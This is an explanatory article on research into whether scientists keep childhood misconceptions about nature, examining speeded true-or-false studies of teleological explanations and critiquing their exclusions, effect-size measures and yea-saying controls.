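# Do scientific experts still hold intuitive misconceptions? Evidence from judgments under time pressure

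## Intuitive theories and how quick judgments are used to detect them

Most educated adults know that the moon revolves around the Earth and that the Earth revolves around the sun. When psychologists ask them to confirm such statements as fast as they can, they are slower and less accurate on the one about the Earth and the sun. Researchers use such delays, usually a fraction of a second, to study what happens to people's childhood ideas about nature once they learn the science that contradicts them. Some of the experiments tested professional scientists, who should be the least likely to hesitate. The question is whether scientific training removes a misconception or only teaches people to suppress it. The answer matters wherever people rely on an expert's quick judgment, including when a person has limited time to decide which of two AI systems arguing for opposite answers is right.

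"The moon circles the Earth" and "the Earth circles the sun" are equally true and have the same grammar, but people come to believe them in different ways. In *The roles of intuition and reflection in understanding science*, a summary of research funded by the James S. McDonnell Foundation, the psychologist Andrew Shtulman suggests that we have always believed the first but had to learn the second. A child sees the sun and the moon cross the sky, feels the ground stay still, and concludes that both circle the Earth. School confirms this belief about the moon but contradicts it about the sun.

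In *Ghosts of Theories Past*, Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011) gave 65 college students 200 true-or-false statements, 20 of them about astronomy. The students were right on 83% of the astronomy statements that agree with intuition and 66% of those that conflict with it. They took an average of 3.70 seconds on the conflicting statements and 3.46 seconds on the others.

### What an intuitive theory is

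An intuitive theory is an untaught explanation of some part of the world. According to Shtulman and Young (2019), in *Why Do Logically Incompatible Beliefs Seem Psychologically Compatible?*, people build these theories in childhood, before any lessons on the subject, from innate concepts, observation and the beliefs of those around them. Holding an intuitive theory is different from lacking a fact. Someone who has never heard of Neptune can learn about it without revising other beliefs, but someone who thinks that the sun circles the Earth must revise a working explanation of day and night, one that predicts well when it will get dark, to learn astronomy.

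Teleology is explanation by purpose. It makes sense for a pencil, which somebody made for writing, and most people also accept it for body parts, such as ears being for hearing. Children extend it further, saying that birds are for flying or that it rains so that flowers can drink. A teleological explanation is unwarranted when it gives a natural thing a purpose it does not have. For example, "the sun makes light so that plants can photosynthesize" is unwarranted because the sun would shine even if there were no plants.

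In this research, animism means equating life with movement, especially movement that a thing seems to start by itself. Young children say the sun and the wind are alive but flowers and trees are not. By about age eight, most have switched to a biological idea of life based on eating, breathing and growing.

Strictly, "vitalism" is the idea that bodies run on a life force or energy, so it is only a loose label for these mistakes about what is alive. According to the review *Vitalistic causality in young children's naive biology* (2004), young children assume that people take in a vital power from food and water that keeps them active, protects them from illness and lets them grow. Children readily extend the idea to animals and even to plants, so a child who reasons this way has reason to judge, correctly, that plants are alive. Shtulman and Harrington (2016), in *Tensions Between Science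 and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, accordingly treat vitalism as the theory that replaces children's earlier psychological one, which explains what bodies do by what people want and think.

The mistakes of naive physics mostly concern motion and heat. According to the impetus theory, a push puts a force inside an object, and the object keeps moving until that force runs out. Robertson, Goodhew and colleagues call this perhaps the most commonly cited student idea about forces, but they caution against assuming that most students hold it in the title of their paper, *Impetus-Force-Like Drawings May Be Less Common Than You Think*. When asked about a coin rising after a toss, many students have drawn an upward force acting on it. A physicist draws only gravity and air drag, because a moving object needs no force to keep it moving. People also tend to think of heat as a substance that flows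 in and out of things and can be trapped in a container. This makes "coats produce heat" sound true and "ice has heat" sound false, when in fact the first is false and the second is true. Another mistake is the belief that heavier things fall faster, which is wrong when there is no air resistance.

Researchers disagree about whether such ideas count as theories. Shtulman and Lombrozo (2016), in *Bundles of Contradiction*, use "theory" for a network of beliefs about causes that works as a scientific theory does, even if the person who holds it cannot put it into words or would reject it when asked. Others, including Andrea diSessa, think everyday beliefs about nature are loosely connected fragments. Shtulman and Harrington reply that people hesitate over nearly all the concepts tested within a given field, and that scientists, whose beliefs are hardly fragmentary, hesitate too. This reply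 is not decisive, since a collection of separate false beliefs could also slow people down across a whole field. The dispute matters little here, because a misconception can survive training whether or not it belongs to a larger system.

### Replacement and coexistence

Researchers on science learning long assumed that learning a scientific theory replaces the intuitive one, which is then no longer available. Shtulman (2014), in *Science v. Intuition*, compares this assumption to remodeling a house, after which nobody can walk through the old floor plan. The rival view, coexistence, is that the intuitive theory stays in the mind after a person learns the science that contradicts it. Many who hold this view also propose that an expert has the intuitive answer first and must suppress it to give the scientific one. Coexistence does not require this, because the two answers could also arise side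 by side and compete.

If scientific theories replace intuitive ones, experts should find counterintuitive statements, where science and intuition disagree, no harder than matched intuitive statements, where they agree, because no intuitive theory remains to interfere. If the two coexist, experts should be slower on counterintuitive statements even when they answer correctly, and should make more mistakes on them, particularly under time pressure.

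Experts matter to this argument because a student may hesitate simply from having learned only half of the science. Shtulman and Lombrozo compare such a student, whose old theory is only partly replaced, to someone who stops halfway through repainting a house. This explanation is much less convincing for a professor of physics, but it is still possible. Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, point out that a physicist who works on string theory may think about the origins of moss no more often than anyone else. A fair test therefore needs statements that the expert knows to be true or false and has had reason to think about.

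Even then, the inference can be wrong in either direction. An expert who shows no delay might still have the old theory, but in a form too weak to interfere. A delay might also occur in someone who has lost the old theory, because people seldom use the scientific fact being tested. For example, "bricks have weight" and "bubbles have weight" differ by only one word, but anyone who has carried a brick has had practice with the first. Shtulman and Lombrozo themselves call the speed and accuracy data only indirect evidence of coexistence.

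Some researchers put more weight on evidence from people with Alzheimer's disease, who show childlike ideas even without a time limit. Patients were more likely than healthy people of the same age to accept that rain exists so that plants and animals have water, and many said that the sun is alive but plants are not. Shtulman argues that if learning science erased such ideas, none would be left to resurface after decades of scientific thinking. This is a good argument, but a patient who has lost their knowledge of biology can still see the sun move, and might form the idea that it is alive afresh.

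Shtulman and Lombrozo favor the explanation that people keep theories they know to be false because those theories remain useful. For example, many people think that a thermostat works like a valve, so that a higher setting makes the heat come faster. This is wrong, but they can still heat their homes. Everyday speech also helps preserve intuitive theories, as when people who have known since primary school that the Earth turns still talk about sunrise.

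### Two measures and two procedures

The usual test is speeded verification, in which people press a key to judge a statement "true" or "false", either as fast as they can or before a deadline. Researchers compare responses to counterintuitive statements and matched intuitive ones using two measures. The lag is the extra time people take to judge the counterintuitive statements correctly. The accuracy gap is the difference in percentage correct between the two types.

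Suppose a chemist judges 20 statements of each kind, first as fast as she can and later, with new statements, under a limit of three seconds each.

| Procedure and measure | Intuitive | Counterintuitive | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As fast as possible: correct answers | 19 of 20 (95%) | 17 of 20 (85%) | Accuracy gap of 10 points |
| As fast as possible: average time when correct | 2.9 seconds | 3.3 seconds | Lag of 0.4 seconds |
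| Three-second deadline: correct answers | 18 of 20 (90%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | Accuracy gap of 25 points |

The lag is the difference between the chemist's own response times, so it does not matter if she reads slowly or has stiff fingers. A colleague who needs 4.0 and 4.4 seconds has the same lag. Leaving out wrong answers also matters, because a wrong answer may be a guess or an intuition she accepted without resistance, and its timing reveals little about how long she takes to override an intuition and answer correctly.

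With no fixed limit, the chemist can spend an extra 0.4 seconds and usually get the answer right, so the conflict shows up mainly as a lag. Under a hard deadline, many of the correct answers she would have given after 3.3 seconds come too late, and she has to respond with whatever answer she has by then. The conflict then shows up as errors, and the lag becomes hard to interpret because the deadline cuts off the slow answers that would have produced it. A lag in one experiment and errors in another can therefore have the same cause, but they have different implications for the expert's reliability. A scientist with a lag but no accuracy gap takes longer on counterintuitive statements but is right about them as often as about intuitive ones.

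### What hurry does by itself

People make more mistakes when they answer faster, whether or not childhood misconceptions are involved. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces the first demonstration of this trade-off in choices to 1911, when the psychologist Henmon asked people which of two nearly equal lines was longer and found that their accuracy varied with the time they took. Most current models explain the trade-off by supposing that a person gathers evidence bit by bit, some of it misleading, and responds when the balance in favor of one answer reaches a threshold. A high threshold gives the misleading evidence time to average out. Someone in a hurry lowers the threshold, answers on less evidence and is misled more often. In a simple task reported in *Movement characteristics impact decision-making and vice versa*, people told to decide quickly cut their median decision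 time from about 1.8 seconds to 1.0, and their median accuracy fell from 86% to 71%.

Shtulman and Valcarcel asked their students to answer as quickly as possible without sacrificing accuracy. Heitz objects to such instructions because the two demands contradict each other. Each person strikes their own balance between speed and accuracy, and may drift back to a natural pace as the session goes on. A deadline gives the experimenter more control, but people guess if it is too short, and it has no effect if it is too long.

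The trade-off between speed and accuracy cannot by itself explain the students' results, however. They were both slower and less accurate on the counterintuitive statements, whereas extra care would have made them slower but more accurate. The two kinds of statement also appeared in random order, so students could not decide in advance to take more care over one kind. Something made the counterintuitive statements harder, though it was not necessarily a surviving childhood theory.

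In deadline experiments, it is easier to mistake a guess for an intuitive judgment, because when there are only two possible answers, every wrong answer to a counterintuitive statement is also the intuitive one. Experimenters therefore add control statements, on which science and intuition agree, to measure how much time pressure alone reduces accuracy. In the invented example, the intuitive statements can serve as controls. The deadline lowered the chemist's score by 5 points on those and by 20 points on the counterintuitive ones, which looks like strong evidence of conflict. But her mistakes rose from one to two on the intuitive statements and from three to seven on the others, so they roughly doubled in both cases. It is not obvious which comparison is right, and the choice can change the conclusion about hidden beliefs.

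Time pressure may also bias people toward answering "true", because people under mental strain tend to agree with whatever is put to them, a habit psychologists call yea-saying. Some of this bias may exist even without a deadline, since the younger adults in Shtulman and Harrington's study were right on 81% of the true statements but only 69% of the false ones. The bias can distort tests of teleology because unwarranted teleological explanations are always false, so a hurried person who presses "true" too often will seem to believe that the sun shines for the benefit of plants. Researchers can address this by comparing such explanations with control statements that are also false. They can also include counterintuitive statements that are true, such as "air is composed of matter", where a habit of saying "true" pushes people toward the scientific answer.

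## Physical scientists judging explanations by purpose in 3.2 seconds

Deborah Kelemen, a psychologist at Boston University, studied children's habit of explaining nature by purpose before looking for it in adults. In *The Human Function Compunction*, Kelemen and Rosset (2009) asked undergraduates to judge whether statements such as "the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life" were good or bad explanations. Each student had a short time limit, a longer one or none. Students with the short limit accepted 61% of the unwarranted purpose-based explanations, and those with no limit accepted 52%. The short limit did not increase errors on control statements, such as the false "hills form because floodwater freezes".

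Students are a weak test of whether people suppress a belief in purpose, because they openly accepted 52% of these explanations when they had unlimited time. Time pressure changed that figure by just nine points. Physical scientists are a better test because they explicitly reject purposes when they explain natural phenomena.

### How the experiment worked

In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013) tested 80 physical scientists. Boston University described them in its announcement of the results as chemists, geologists and physicists from universities such as Harvard, MIT and Yale. For comparison, the team also tested 179 undergraduates, and 49 college graduates from the local community who were about the same age as the scientists.

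Everyone judged 100 statements about why things happen, pressing one key for "true" and another for "false". Thirty were test statements that gave unwarranted teleological explanations of nature, such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". The other 70 were controls. *Cultural influences on the teleological stance* (Rottman, Zhu and colleagues, 2017), a later study that used the same procedure in Beijing, divides the controls into four kinds. The examples below come from Patheos' *Under pressure, even scientists say things exist for a purpose* (2012), an account of the American experiment.

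| Control statements | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True, by cause | 20 | Conception occurs because sperm and eggs fuse together |
| False, by cause | 30 | Snowflakes are white because they are symmetrical |
| True, by purpose | 10 | Children wear mittens in winter to keep their hands warm |
| False, by purpose | 10 | Window blinds have slats so that they can capture dust |

The statement about window blinds is a good control because it has the same grammar as the test statements and blinds do collect dust. Someone who accepted anything containing "so that", or who checked only whether the stated result happens, would wrongly accept it. But there were only ten controls of this kind.

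Half of each group answered without a time limit. The other half had 3,200 milliseconds per statement, which the experimenters chose so that almost everybody would have just enough time to read and respond. For the Beijing version, Rottman and colleagues timed pilot participants reading the Mandarin statements and set the limit at 5.3 seconds, two standard deviations above their average. If reading times follow a bell curve, about one reading in forty takes longer than that. The next statement appeared even if someone hadn't answered in time. Each block of ten mixed three test statements with seven controls, and participants got used to the pace in two practice blocks.

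Each participant answered either with a time limit or without one, so the experiment compared different scientists. It did not test whether the same scientist would reject a statement without a time limit but accept it with one.

Kelemen and colleagues also left 71 people out of the analysis, a large number compared with groups of 80 and 49. Experimenters who use speeded tasks often remove participants who cannot keep up or who make many mistakes on the controls, since their answers may be guesses. But a tight deadline produces more of these participants than an unlimited condition does, so removing them can leave a hurried group that is more able than the unhurried one. That would tend to hide an effect of hurry on the test statements, but it would also make performance on the controls look less affected by hurry than it is.

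### The scientists' answers

Scientists with no time limit accepted 15% of the unwarranted explanations, or about four of 27, and hurried scientists accepted 29%, or about eight. The 27 exclude three test statements that the experimenters dropped. Averaged over both conditions, the scientists accepted 22%, the undergraduates 51% and the community members 47%.

The time limit raised acceptance of the test statements by 14 points but raised errors on the controls by only 3, so a general rise in errors under time pressure does not explain most of the increase. The 3-point figure is weaker evidence against yea-saying, which causes mistakes on the 40 false controls but prevents them on the 30 true ones, so an average over all 70 can hide it. Jarrett (2012), *The unscientific thinking that forever lingers in the minds of physics professors*, reports that time pressure barely affected the scientists'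 judgments of other false statements, which indicates that they were not simply agreeing with everything when hurried.

The scientists may still have been agreeing when in doubt. Few people need to think about a control statement such as "snowflakes are white because they are symmetrical", but even unhurried scientists got 15% of the test statements wrong. Time pressure could impair harder judgments more, whether or not an intuition is involved. In *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?*, Roberts, Handley and Polito also challenge the method on statistical and sampling grounds.

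The most telling result is that Kelemen and colleagues found no significant interaction between group and speed, meaning that the effect of hurry did not differ reliably from one group to another. If scientific training had replaced the intuition, the time limit should have hurt the scientists' performance less than everyone else's, ideally by no more than the few points they lost on the controls. Whether because of training or something else that sets them apart, the scientists accepted far fewer unwarranted explanations than the students at either pace, but hurry increased both groups' acceptance by about the same amount.

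This fits coexistence better than replacement, but it doesn't show that time pressure affected both groups equally. With about 40 scientists and 25 community members in each condition, a moderate difference between the groups could easily have gone undetected. As with the invented chemist's scores, the comparison also depends on how the effect is measured. The scientists' mistakes nearly doubled, from 15% to 29%. If the students' acceptance also rose by 14 points around their average of 51%, it would have gone from about 44% to 58%, an increase of only a third. The scientists' odds of accepting an unwarranted explanation rose 2.3-fold, while the students' would have risen about 1.8-fold. So time pressure affected the scientists more than the students on some scales, and training doesn't seem to have protected the scientists on any of them.

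Time pressure had a similar effect in other samples. Rottman and colleagues tested 105 students in Beijing, partly to see whether the habit comes from growing up among people who talk about a creator. These students mostly did not believe in gods, rating their belief at 1.81 on a scale from 1 to 5. The time limit still raised their acceptance of the test statements by 14 points and their errors on the controls by 6. The difference between those two increases was only just significant (p = 0.041). In *Means to an end*, Davenport and Coley (2025) gave undergraduates in Boston nine statements adapted from this research. Those who had to answer within two seconds accepted an average of 5.86, while those who had to wait ten seconds accepted 4.52. This is a different comparison, because the forced wait may have led people to think longer than they normally would.

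Rottman and colleagues also mention an unpublished study, by a team that included Rottman and Kelemen, that failed to replicate the effect. The participants in Beijing and at Davenport and Coley's university were students, so their results support a general effect of time pressure but don't show how expertise changes it.

### English and history professors

Kelemen and colleagues ran a second study to test whether knowledge of science explained why the scientists accepted so many fewer unwarranted explanations than the students and community members. It compared the scientists with humanities scholars at the same career stage. Boston University describes these scholars as professors of English and history, and Patheos puts their number at 73. They knew substantially less about science, but their overall acceptance did not differ from the scientists'. Like the scientists, they accepted more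 unwarranted explanations when hurried.

Kelemen and colleagues conclude that a long education reduces unwarranted teleological explanation but that specializing in science does not reduce it further. They think the tendency arises early in life and, as Jarrett quotes them, "gets masked rather than replaced".

The community members had finished college, many of them long before, yet they accepted 47% of the mistaken purpose-based explanations, hardly less than the undergraduates. If education is responsible, most of the benefit must come from graduate school or academic work. Academic careers may also attract people who were always more careful with such statements. The study can't separate training from selection because it compared people who had already chosen their careers. Reading habits may matter too. "Trees produce oxygen, and animals breathe it" is true and becomes a mistake only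 when "so that" links the two facts, a 

change in wording that English professors are trained to notice.

If that guess is right, the scientists are harder to use as evidence about replacement. Historians who have learned much less of the science rejected these explanations as often as physicists did. So the physicists' advantage over students may have little to do with physics, and the effect of hurry on physicists may be weak evidence of what learning physics does to an intuitive theory. The comparison with humanities scholars makes the effect of hurry look more general but less clearly related to scientific expertise.

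### Who accepts more of these explanations

The researchers also measured people's knowledge of science, their ability to suppress a ready response, and their beliefs about God and nature. If experts have to suppress a teleological intuition, people who are worse at suppressing responses should accept more unwarranted explanations. The Stroop task is a standard measure of this ability. People name a word's ink color while ignoring the word itself, for example "red" printed in blue.

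In Beijing, Rottman and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.06) between Stroop performance and acceptance of the test statements. This is only weak evidence against suppression, because with about a hundred people the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.25, and holding back a color word may require a different ability from holding back an explanation.

Results from a different measure give suppression more support. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* reports that among 289 people in the United Kingdom, those who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, accepted fewer unwarranted teleological explanations (a correlation of −0.35). In one puzzle, Mark and Adam have a combined age of 28, and Mark is 20 years older. Adam is four, but many people first think he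 is eight. Checking answers carefully helps with these puzzles, so the correlation could also arise because careful readers do better on both tasks, without suppressing a childhood theory.

The Beijing students who scored higher on tests of biology and geoscience accepted fewer of the explanations, with correlations of −0.35 and −0.30. But American scientists did no better than humanities professors. The results may differ because students who know more science are often stronger students in general, whereas professors in every field were mostly strong students.

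Jarrett reports that scientists with religious beliefs, or with a belief in Mother Nature as one big organism, were more prone to accept unwarranted explanations under time pressure. However, *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* reports that belief in God did not predict acceptance among the scientists or the humanities scholars once Kelemen and colleagues accounted for the belief that "Nature is a powerful being". Belief in God did predict acceptance among the undergraduates and community members. For the academics, then, the belief about nature seems to matter more. A scientist who holds it may consciously believe that the ozone layer exists to protect the Earth. Such beliefs could help explain why scientists accepted some of the explanations even without time pressure. They do less to explain why hurried scientists accepted twice as many,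 since a conscious belief should affect their answers with or without time pressure.

### Moss, ozone and the answer key

Kelemen and colleagues dropped three of the 30 test statements because scientists with no time limit accepted them. This was reasonable, since an answer that experts give with time to think is a poor example of a hurried mistake. Dropping the statements probably had little effect on the main result. If hurried and unhurried scientists accepted those three equally often, keeping them would have reduced the 14-point difference to about 12.6. In Beijing, Rottman and colleagues planned to drop the same three, and restoring every item they had excluded did not change the overall pattern.

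The experimenters had marked all 30 statements as false, but the experts disagreed on three of them. The other 27 are a bigger worry, because some of them are nearly true on one reading. "Birds transfer seeds in order to help plants germinate" is false as a description of what birds are trying to do, but many plants have fruit because it attracts animals that spread the seeds, and a biologist might well say that this is what fruit is for. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* raises the same difficulty about its own statements on COVID-19. People who agree that the virus spreads "in order to infect new hosts" may only mean that natural selection favors viruses that do. A scientist with 3.2 seconds has little time to work out which meaning the experimenter intended. But this doesn't excuse agreeing with every statement, such as the one that the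 Earth has an ozone layer in order to protect it from ultraviolet light, since natural selection had no part in producing the ozone layer.

Another problem is that the sample consisted of chemists, geologists and physicists, while most of the test statements that Rottman and colleagues give as examples are about biology. These concern birds spreading seeds, germs becoming resistant to drugs, and moss that supposedly forms around rocks to stop soil erosion. The other example is about the ozone layer, a subject for chemists and some geologists. Many of the people Kelemen and colleagues tested resemble Shtulman and Young's string theorist, who has no special reason to think about moss. On the biology statements, a physicist may be hardly more of an expert than a historian, which would help explain why the two groups did equally well.

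A physicist who knows that moss cannot plan for the soil can reject the statement about moss without knowing any botany. Scientists with no time limit rejected 85% of the test statements, so most of them either knew the answers or could work them out.

Working out an answer takes time, however, so a physicist applying a general principle to moss for the first time may do worse under a deadline from lack of practice. The ozone statement could help distinguish between these explanations. If hurried chemists who study the atmosphere accepted it as often as hurried physicists did, lack of practice would be a weak explanation. But 80 scientists divided equally among three disciplines and two conditions would leave only about 13 in each group, too few to answer the question with a single statement.

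## A preregistered check on what the time limit reveals

Hurried people accept more unwarranted teleological explanations, and Kelemen's group infers that hurrying exposes a belief they normally suppress. Roberts and colleagues tested that inference in two studies, published in *Collabra: Psychology* in September 2022. They preregistered both, posting their predictions before collecting the data. Roberts had used the same method in 2020 and made the same inference that the team later criticized.

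They object that experimenters exclude more people from the hurried group than from the unhurried one, so the two groups may no longer be comparable. They add that comparisons in percentage points don't account for people differing far more on the teleological statements than on the controls, and that hurry may simply make people press "true".

The first study had 273 participants, all native English speakers recruited online, none with more than an undergraduate degree. Each person judged 28 unwarranted teleological explanations, such as "The Earth has a moon in order to control the tides", along with 35 true controls and 35 false ones, such as "Pebbles have rounded edges because they are little" and "Houses have doorbells in order to make dogs bark". One group had 3.2 seconds per statement, the same limit the scientists had, and the other had no limit. The second study repeated the procedure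 with 250 first-year psychology students at Macquarie University in Australia.

The table gives average accuracy after exclusions, so lower accuracy on the teleological statements means that people accepted more of them.

| Study and statements | No limit | 3.2 seconds | Fall in points | Cohen's d | Fall in normal-curve units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: teleological | 62% | 45% | 17 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
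| First: false controls | 95% | 86% | 8 | 1.03 | 0.56 |
| First: true controls | 95% | 90% | 5 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Second: teleological | 61% | 40% | 21 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| Second: false controls | 95% | 85% | 11 | 1.48 | 0.61 |
| Second: true controls | 91% | 89% | 2 | 0.32 | 0.11 |

Some falls differ by a point from the percentages beside them because of rounding.

### The people left out

Roberts and colleagues used the usual exclusion rule. Everyone had to judge at least 80% of the controls correctly, and hurried participants also had to answer at least 75% of the teleological statements in time. In the first study, the rule removed 62 of the 162 hurried participants and 11 of the 111 others. In the second, it removed 76 of 125 hurried students (61%) and 6 of 125 others (5%), leaving 49 hurried students to compare with 119 others.

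In the first study, the excluded participants also scored lower on an extended Cognitive Reflection Test, averaging 2.4 out of 7 against 3.6 for the rest. People who do badly on that test tend to accept more teleological explanations (the correlation was −0.41 in the first study and −0.22 in the second), so the exclusions probably lowered the hurried group's acceptance, as Roberts and colleagues note. This is a good reason to distrust the size of the effect, but it gives little reason to think that hurry has no effect on these statements.

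The same rule also makes the fall on the controls look smaller than it was. If the researchers included the people it excluded, both falls would probably grow, but the published averages don't show which would grow more.

In the Beijing experiment, Rottman and colleagues kept every student in their main analysis and still found a larger effect on the teleological statements, so exclusions can't have produced the difference in that sample. They found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis without 11 students who had judged only 60% to 80% of the controls correctly.

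### Three ways to measure the same fall

In the first study, time pressure lowered scores by 17 points on the teleological statements and by 8 points on the false controls. Roberts and colleagues conclude that it affected the false controls more because they use Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two group averages by the typical spread of scores within a group. Scores on the teleological statements had a standard deviation of about 22 points, because some people reject nearly all of these explanations and others accept most of them. The standard deviation on the false controls was only about 8.5. The standardized effect is therefore smaller for the teleological statements (17/22, or about 0.77) than for the false controls (8/8.5, or about 0.94).

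So d measures how far hurry moves people's scores compared with how much those scores differ anyway. It is useful for estimating how easily one could tell a hurried person from an unhurried one by their score, but less so for estimating how badly hurry disrupts a kind of judgment, because it depends on how much the participants' scores happen to vary. In the first study, for example, scores on the controls fell by 8 points for false statements, 5 for true ones and 7 overall, but d was higher overall (1.31) than for either kind alone. Hurry can't have harmed the controls as a whole more than it harmed both halves. Averaging over more statements raised d by bringing people's scores closer together. The 80% cutoff also narrows the spread of control scores, which can inflate d further.

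Roberts and colleagues support their conclusion with significance tests comparing the teleological statements with the false controls (p = .001 in the first study and .003 in the second). But they ran these tests on accuracy scores, so the tests compare drops in points, and accuracy dropped by more points on the teleological statements. The significant results therefore support the pattern that Kelemen's group reported, not the reverse. Showing that one d is larger than the other would take a different test. In the first study, the 95% confidence intervals for the two values, 0.49 to 1.09 and 0.72 to 1.34, overlap heavily.

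Percentage points have their own weakness, because a point means more near the ends of the scale. Falling from 95% to 86% correct nearly triples a person's errors, while falling from 62% to 45% increases them by less than half. One way to allow for this is to assume that every judgment rests on an inner impression of whether the statement is right. These impressions vary between judgments along a bell curve, and a person answers correctly when the impression falls on the correct side of a cutoff.

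An accuracy of 50% then means that the center of the curve is at the cutoff. For the teleological statements, the center is 0.305 standard deviations on the correct side at 62% and 0.126 on the wrong side at 45%, so time pressure moved it by about 0.43. For the false controls, 95% corresponds to 1.645 and 86% to 1.080, a move of about 0.56. Since the published drop is 8 points rather than 9, the exact figure is probably just over 0.5. On this scale, time pressure affected the false controls slightly more than the teleological statements in both studies.

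This conversion assumes that impressions vary equally for both kinds of statement, and that hurry shifts the curve without widening it. It also treats a group's average as if it came from one typical person judging one typical statement. Percentage points are the right measure of how many extra mistakes to expect from a hurried person, which is about 17 per hundred teleological statements and 8 per hundred false controls. Normal-curve units are more suitable for comparing how much hurry disrupted different kinds of thinking, if the assumptions hold.

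### Pressing "true" when in doubt

Earlier experimenters averaged the true and false controls together, which can hide a tendency to say yes under time pressure. In Beijing, for example, if the students made all their extra control errors on the false statements, errors on those would have risen by about 10 points rather than the averaged 6, not far short of the 14-point rise on the teleological statements. Roberts and colleagues analyzed the two kinds separately and found that most of the extra errors were on the false ones. They argue that nobody secretly believes that sticky notes are sticky because they are yellow, so accepting more false statements under pressure can't by itself be evidence of a hidden belief.

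That is correct but incomplete. A tendency to answer "true" would, on its own, have raised people's scores on the true controls, but those scores also fell slightly. Time pressure led people to accept some false statements and reject some true ones, with a lean toward answering "true".

To estimate how much this lean could explain, suppose that hurried people judge most statements as they would with unlimited time and guess on the rest. The control scores in the first study fit this model if people guessed on 16% of statements and chose "true" for 63% of their guesses. The same guessing would have lowered accuracy on the teleological statements from 62% to 58%, but it fell to 45%. In the second study, the model predicts 56%, but the students scored 40%. To produce falls that large, people would have had to guess on more than half of the teleological statements. If they had chosen "true" and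 "false" equally often when guessing, their accuracy couldn't have fallen below 50%, however often they guessed.

The model doesn't rule out yea-saying, since people may well guess more on statements they find harder. But the model makes it unlikely that the yea-saying seen on the controls explains most of the rise. Something about the teleological statements seems to lead hurried people to agree, though it need not be a belief in purpose. For example, they may notice only that the moon does influence the tides.

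The statement about doorbells, like Kelemen's about window blinds, is a better control for this than the one about pebbles. Roberts and colleagues included ten false purpose statements of this kind but combined them with 25 false causal ones, so their averages don't show whether time pressure makes people accept any plausible-sounding purpose or only purposes in nature.

Time pressure can also change answers for reasons that have little to do with hidden beliefs. In *Rushing to Appear Virtuous*, Protzko, Zedelius and Schooler (2019) gave 1,500 Americans ten true-or-false statements about themselves, such as "I have never intensely disliked anyone". They told some participants to answer each one within 11 seconds and others to think for longer than that. The hurried participants gave 5.07 flattering answers on average, and the others gave 4.72 (d = 0.14). A second sample of 1,500 showed a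 similar difference (d = 0.11).

A tendency to answer "true" can't explain this result, because the flattering answer was "true" for five statements and "false" for the other five. Exclusions can't explain it either, because Protzko and colleagues analyzed all participants in their assigned groups, including those who ignored the time instructions. The effect is small, but it is a reason not to treat hurried answers as more candid. It doesn't help explain the scientists' mistakes, though. The respectable answer for a physicist is presumably that nature has no purposes, so a wish to look good should have made hurried scientists accept fewer explanations that appeal to purpose.

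### Accepting and rejecting take equally long

If people must suppress a teleological intuition before they can reject an explanation, rejecting it should take longer than accepting it. Roberts and colleagues checked this among participants with no time limit. In the first study, correct rejections took an average of 4.46 seconds and mistaken acceptances took 4.35. In the second, the averages were 4.81 and 4.90 seconds. Neither difference was significant, and Bayesian tests favored no difference over some difference by about 6 to 1 and 13 to 1, respectively. The result was the same when they looked only at statements that divided people almost evenly.

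This is their most direct evidence against suppression, but it doesn't rule out a short delay. Judging by the reported test statistics, the two studies together are compatible with a difference of nearly 0.3 seconds in either direction. Shtulman and Valcarcel found a lag of 0.24 seconds on astronomy statements, and a delay of that size could have gone undetected among people who took more than four seconds to answer.

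The comparison also differs from the one usually used to show a lag, because Roberts and colleagues compared right answers with wrong ones. Some people may have wrongly accepted an explanation at once, while others thought about it for a long time and still got it wrong. Averaging their response times would hide the quick mistakes.

Roberts and colleagues suggest that an educated adult may think of the purpose and the physical cause equally readily, in which case a deadline wouldn't necessarily favor the purpose. They don't conclude that teleological intuitions are absent. In their account the two kinds of explanation still coexist, but they don't claim that the teleological one comes first.

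### Other tests of the same effect

Liquin and Lombrozo (2018), in *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations*, had already found that time pressure impaired judgments of the control statements about as much as judgments of unwarranted teleological explanations. Their fifth experiment gave Kelemen's statements to 171 American adults recruited online, 77 of whom had 4.2 seconds to judge each one. Time pressure raised the odds of accepting an unwarranted explanation about 1.7-fold (p = .01), which replicated the basic effect. But errors on the control statements also rose, from 10% to 20%, and the two effects didn't differ reliably (p = .76).

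This is a better test than the one by Roberts and colleagues in two respects. Liquin and Lombrozo screened people mainly with a memory test and an attention check, not by their accuracy on the controls, and excluded similar proportions of both groups. They also analyzed individual answers in terms of odds, which allows for differences between people and between statements and for the limited room near the ends of the scale. But their participants made far more mistakes on the controls than Kelemen's, who got an average of 7% wrong. They had only four practice statements and no breaks, and people paid by the task may rush even without a deadline. If hurried participants were often failing to keep up, a specific effect on teleological statements would be harder to detect.

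Liquin and Lombrozo also offer a different account, that people accept these explanations because the thing seems well suited to its supposed purpose. After the main task, participants rated this fit from 1 to 7. Each extra point multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 1.6 in the hurried group and 2.1 in the unhurried one. If fit were a quick first impression that people correct when they have time, it should have mattered more in the hurried group. It mattered less, though Liquin and Lombrozo caution that random errors under time pressure could also have weakened the link.

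An earlier picture task from Kelemen's group controls better for yea-saying. In *The divided mind of a disbeliever*, Järnefelt, Canfield and Kelemen (2015) showed people photographs of things like giraffes and mountains and asked whether "any being" had purposefully made them. Hurried participants had 865 milliseconds to answer. Other participants judged whether a human had made the things in the same photographs. People who press "yes" out of haste should do so on that question too.

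| Non-religious participants | "Any being" made it: no limit → hurried | A human made it: no limit → hurried |
|---|---|---|
| North Americans recruited online | 22% → 38% | 7% → 9% |
| Members of North American atheist and secular groups | 3% → 16% | 1% → 4% |
| Finns | 12% → 22% | 3% → 8% |

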